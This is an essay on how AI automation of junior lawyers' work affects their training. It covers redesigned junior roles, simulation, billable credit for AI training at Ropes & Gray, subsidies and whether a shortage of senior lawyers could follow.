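Repetitive work may not have taught lawyers judgment, though people often assume it did because good judgment came after it. Today's partners reviewed thousands of documents when they were young, but so did many associates who never developed good judgment. Partners also spent those years watching negotiations, meeting clients and having their drafts corrected, any of which could have taught them more than the documents did.

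In *The training crisis*, Roberts and Wilkins (2026) believe that reviewing documents teaches associates what normal clauses look like and where to look for risks. Yet they concede that nobody has shown that long nights of document review effectively teach even the narrow skill of spotting privileged material. They add that busy partners may not fairly distribute the real opportunities to learn.

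Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, names drafting, research and calibration as ways legal work may build expertise. A junior who drafts a clause, sees a partner rewrite it and hears the reason gets feedback on their own decision, while one who marks 500 emails and never hears which were wrong gets almost none. Automating that email review would therefore remove little learning, but automating the drafting could remove a good deal.

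By 2012, firms had moved most document review away from associates, and the associates who started then are now senior enough to be partners. Comparing them with older partners could help show whether document review was essential to learning the job, although much else about training changed over the same period.

The mistake is easiest to spot when someone lists the tasks partners once did but doesn't say what each task taught, who gave feedback, or how lawyers who skipped it turned out.

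### How firms can redesign junior jobs

A firm can hire fewer graduates, or none, and recruit experienced lawyers instead, as the AI-based firm General Legal does. This avoids the early loss in the worked example and brings in people who can check AI output straight away. The strategy depends on other firms continuing to train graduates. Roberts and Wilkins warn that if every firm left training to others, there would soon be few trained lawyers to hire.

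Firms could instead hire as many graduates as before and train them through simulation. Associates could practise hundreds of negotiations, including rare ones, without risking a client's money. AI could also tutor them. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, professors wrote answers to 40 typical questions about contract law, then judged answers without knowing which came from AI. The AI answers did better, but the comparison didn't test whether students learned more from them.

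Roberts and Wilkins doubt that simulation is enough, because people pay closer attention when a mistake has real consequences. They point out that airlines have used simulators for years, yet pilots still fly as co-pilots before they take command. A firm would therefore need to combine simulation with supervised work for real clients.

Firms can also give juniors harder work earlier. Emma Danks of the London firm Taylor Wessing told LexisNexis that AI will involve juniors in complex work much sooner, and that firms must then deliberately build their judgment. Tony Randle of Shoosmiths, another UK firm, said it designs its AI tools to show the reasoning behind their answers so that juniors learn while using them. In the basic calculation, shifting a modest amount of senior work to juniors was enough to preserve most of the juniors' hours. But Bhavisa Patel of Eversheds Sutherland raised the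 concern that juniors may not recognise a bad answer. Partners therefore have to spend more time supervising, at least at first.

The fourth option is for the firm to pay for training instead of the client. Ropes & Gray, a large law firm, lets first-year associates count about 400 hours a year of AI training towards their billable target, according to its *How AI Is Changing Law Firm Training Strategies* (2025). The target is 1,900 hours, and associates can also spend the time on simulations and testing new ways of working, according to Legal Cheek's *Ropes & Gray encourages junior lawyers to spend 20% of billable time* (2025). Above the Law's *The Grace to Dabble* (2025) describes Ropes & Gray as one of two large firms giving up billable hours, and perhaps revenue, to develop young lawyers.

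City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit* reports that the firm has since extended the programme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. In the United States, 25 teams of summer associates and first-years competed to build AI tools for legal work. Partner Elizabeth Reza said that billable credit put the project on the same footing as their other work, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

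If clients would otherwise have paid for those 400 hours, the firm loses about $313,000 in revenue per associate, at the $783 an hour that the top-paying firm in the earlier example collects. If software has already removed the work, the firm loses little revenue and mainly pays a salary it owed anyway. For a newly qualified lawyer in London on £165,000, a fifth of base pay is £33,000. Training time therefore costs the firm less as automation advances, but the firm also has less income from juniors to pay for it.

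Most of this credit is for learning AI tools, which Roberts and Wilkins think takes weeks or months. Legal judgment takes years to develop, so a firm that wanted to protect that learning could give the same credit for sitting in on negotiations or redrafting a contract after a partner's comments.

Smaller firms may need outside money to train associates. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when employers provide certified training. In the worked example, a refund of 80% of the $150,000 salary would cover the $120,000 loss on an associate whose hours had fallen by half. Associates could instead agree to work for lower pay after training, as Kellogg Insight suggests, but this would shift the cost to them.

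### Will there be enough senior lawyers?

People who expect AI to make juniors more valuable argue that it removes the dullest part of their training and helps them understand difficult material sooner. Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI well can make someone a better and faster lawyer (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). Randle expects AI to shorten the time juniors need to become proficient. Jagdip Panesar of Clifford Chance compares AI with medical scanners and design software, which raised fears about lost skills but exposed professionals to more complex problems.

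Roberts and Wilkins expect a shortage of senior lawyers instead. Each firm saves money by automating junior work, but together the firms remove the training that lawyers need to be able to check the software. They also expect AI's errors to become harder to notice as it improves. Anyone can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a lawyer who has not negotiated many similar clauses may not notice that a plausible one fails to protect the client.

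A smaller intake need not cause a shortage of partners, because most associates at large firms never become partners there. Suppose a firm hires 100 graduates a year and ten of them eventually become partners. If it cuts the intake to 70, it can still fill ten partnerships a year if about 14% make partner instead of 10%, which better teaching might achieve. If teaching gets worse and only 7% are good enough, the firm gets about five partners. It may also need fewer senior lawyers if software lets each one handle more work, or more of them if checking the software's output takes up their time.

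A shortage of experienced lawyers would take years to appear. If firms hired fewer new lawyers in 2028, the number with eight years' experience would fall in 2036. Experienced lawyers could then demand higher pay, which would give firms a reason to train more recruits, but those recruits would need another eight years to gain the same experience.
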